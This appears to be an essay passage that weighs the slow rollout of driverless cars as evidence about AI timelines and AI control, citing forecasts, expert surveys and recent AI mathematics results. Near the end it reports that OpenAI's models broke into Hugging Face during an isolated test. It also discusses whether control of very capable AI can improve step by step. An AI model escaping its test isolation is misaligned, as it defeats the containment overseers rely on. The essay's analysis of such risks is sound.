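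The rapid spread of generative AI shows that adoption is not always slow. A more serious objection is that some dangers don't require wide adoption. An AI company can use a model in its own research without any customer or city council agreeing to adopt it. METR (2025), an organization that tests leading AI models, notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. If that happened, very capable systems could exist well before most of the economy had adopted their predecessors. METR also notes that researchers disagree significantly about what their measurements of AI's research ability imply.

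Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's Autopilot software until 2022, cited self-driving cars to argue for patience about AI. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put general AI about a decade away and described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines". An impressive demonstration reaches only the first nine, or 90% reliability. Getting from there to 99% takes about as much work again, as does getting from 99% to 99.9%.

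Suppose a demonstration car makes a serious mistake once every 100 miles. Passengers would probably find it flawless, since most would never see a mistake. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a police-reportable crash about once every 250,000 miles, so the car has to become 2,500 times as reliable to match them. That takes a little more than three tenfold improvements. If each one takes two years, the product arrives almost seven years after the demonstration.

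Patel replied in the interview that carmakers had to teach their software to see and use common sense almost from scratch, whereas language models already have much of that ability. Karpathy doubted that they get it without further work. Another reply, which turns out to matter more, is that many tasks don't need the extra nines of reliability.

Automated cars also provide evidence about how companies behave. Cummings warned regulators that carmakers habitually excuse their technology and blame its users, and said that companies should not police themselves. Later in 2023, Cruise did not mention in its first reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, which supports her view. This lesson depends little on the technology, so it should also apply to companies that build general AI.

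But the industry also includes Waymo, which publishes data that outsiders can check, and California was able to punish Cruise for concealment by suspending its permits. Together, these cases suggest that firms behave differently and that regulators need some power to punish concealment, a less alarming conclusion than Cruise's case alone would support. Experts' trust in companies varies with where they work. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business.

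Some researchers see crash reporting as a model for monitoring AI in general. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* both use driverless cars to calculate incident rates. A mandatory list of failures would at least show regulators which problems recur. However, cars are an unusually easy case, since it is clear what counts as a collision and miles driven are a natural denominator for the rate. A chatbot that gives advice or an agent that writes software has no obvious equivalent of a mile. Records of other AI failures would probably have the same gaps as the car records.

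### How far the comparison with driving holds

The physical danger of self-driving cars is only partly comparable to the risks of other AI systems. A self-driving car can kill someone within a second of a mistake, before anyone has time to review its decision. The same is true of robots and weapons, but most of what language models produce is text or code that a person can inspect before using it. But one crash kills a few people at most, while the catastrophes in Saeri and colleagues' study involve at least a million deaths.

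The lesson from self-driving cars about rare cases applies better to other AI systems. An AI agent that handles email, money or software will encounter situations its developers never imagined, just as a self-driving car encounters an odd-shaped bus. The lesson about regulation applies least well, because a robotaxi company needs permission to operate on public streets, while an AI company usually doesn't need permission to use a new model in its own offices.

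The most important difference between mathematics and driving may be that somebody can check a proof and try again if it is wrong. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of a theorem once in every thousand attempts. After 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is over 99%, and a computer can discard the rest. A model can therefore be useful in mathematics even if most of its attempts fail, whereas a car that completed one trip in a thousand would be useless.

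On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. OpenAI had published its own mathematical results in October, which Klainerman (2026) cites in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*.

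In 2023, the AI Impacts respondents estimated that AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carried a million-dollar prize. The respondents thought wiring a new house would be easier, and gave a robot an even chance of doing it within 17 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that two years later, a quarter of surveyed experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

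Programming, where a computer can also check much of the work, produced a similar surprise. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on the monthly panel expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. But forecasters don't always guess too low. When Epoch AI checked predictions about 2025, the median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research.

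The table compares driving with two things people might use it to predict: how quickly AI will become more capable and how hard it will be to control.

| | Driverless cars | AI that proves theorems or improves AI | Control of a very capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failed attempt | Possibly a life | Mostly computing time | Possibly a catastrophe |
| Can anyone check the result before it matters? | Rarely | Yes for proofs, partly for research | Only partly |
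| Who has to agree first? | Regulators and passengers | Usually just the company | The company, and any regulator with power over it |
| Small failures to learn from | Thousands of reported crashes | As many as the company can afford | Few so far |

Driving resembles the last column more than the middle one. The slow progress of driverless cars is therefore fairly weak evidence that general AI is far away, but better evidence that making it dependable will take a long time. Someone could accept Karpathy's account of the nines and become more worried, because AI's capabilities might grow as quickly as they have in mathematics while control of it improves as slowly as driverless cars have.

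One weakness of this argument is that companies can test a model in isolation many times before they rely on it, much as Waymo tests its software in simulation. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such a test, which revealed the problem with little harm but also showed that the isolation can fail. A central disagreement is whether more capable systems would also fail in small ways first. If they would, developers could improve control step by step, as they did with cars.

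Forecasters shortened their timelines in response to the progress of 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. Before that, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

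Three days later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

Mathematics may be as unrepresentative as driving, but in the opposite direction. AI research lies somewhere between them, because computers can score many experiments automatically but cannot identify which questions are worth asking. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

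### Where expert concern comes from

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist whom Field quotes, distinguishes two ways of thinking about AI safety. Researchers who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing or past systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach start from very advanced systems and reason about how they would behave, even if nobody can build them yet. Driverless cars are useful evidence for the engineering approach but nearly irrelevant to the philosophical one.

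Concern about extinction has mostly come from theoretical argument rather than experience with deployed systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that estimates of existential risk rely heavily on theory, expert judgment and reasoning about hypothetical scenarios, because there is no historical record to draw on. Expert surveys reflect this. When Grace and colleagues asked about the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want, they did not mention an accident. They summarized an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field.

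Experts' concern about nearer harms probably comes more from deployed systems, though not from cars. In the same survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. In Pew's survey, 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% about biased decisions. Chatbots and other software already in use had produced many examples of both.

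Tests of leading models now provide a third kind of evidence. Like crash records, they concern real systems, but they measure abilities that matter for general AI, such as carrying out long research tasks or breaking into computers. METR's comment about disagreement also applies to these tests, because their results do not show what a more capable successor would do.

Some individual estimates are now far above the survey medians. Klainerman reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without giving a date, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years. Williams assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so his figure is partly a judgment about institutions. The record of driverless cars is relevant to that judgment because it shows how companies behaved when their product killed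 someone and how quickly regulators reacted.
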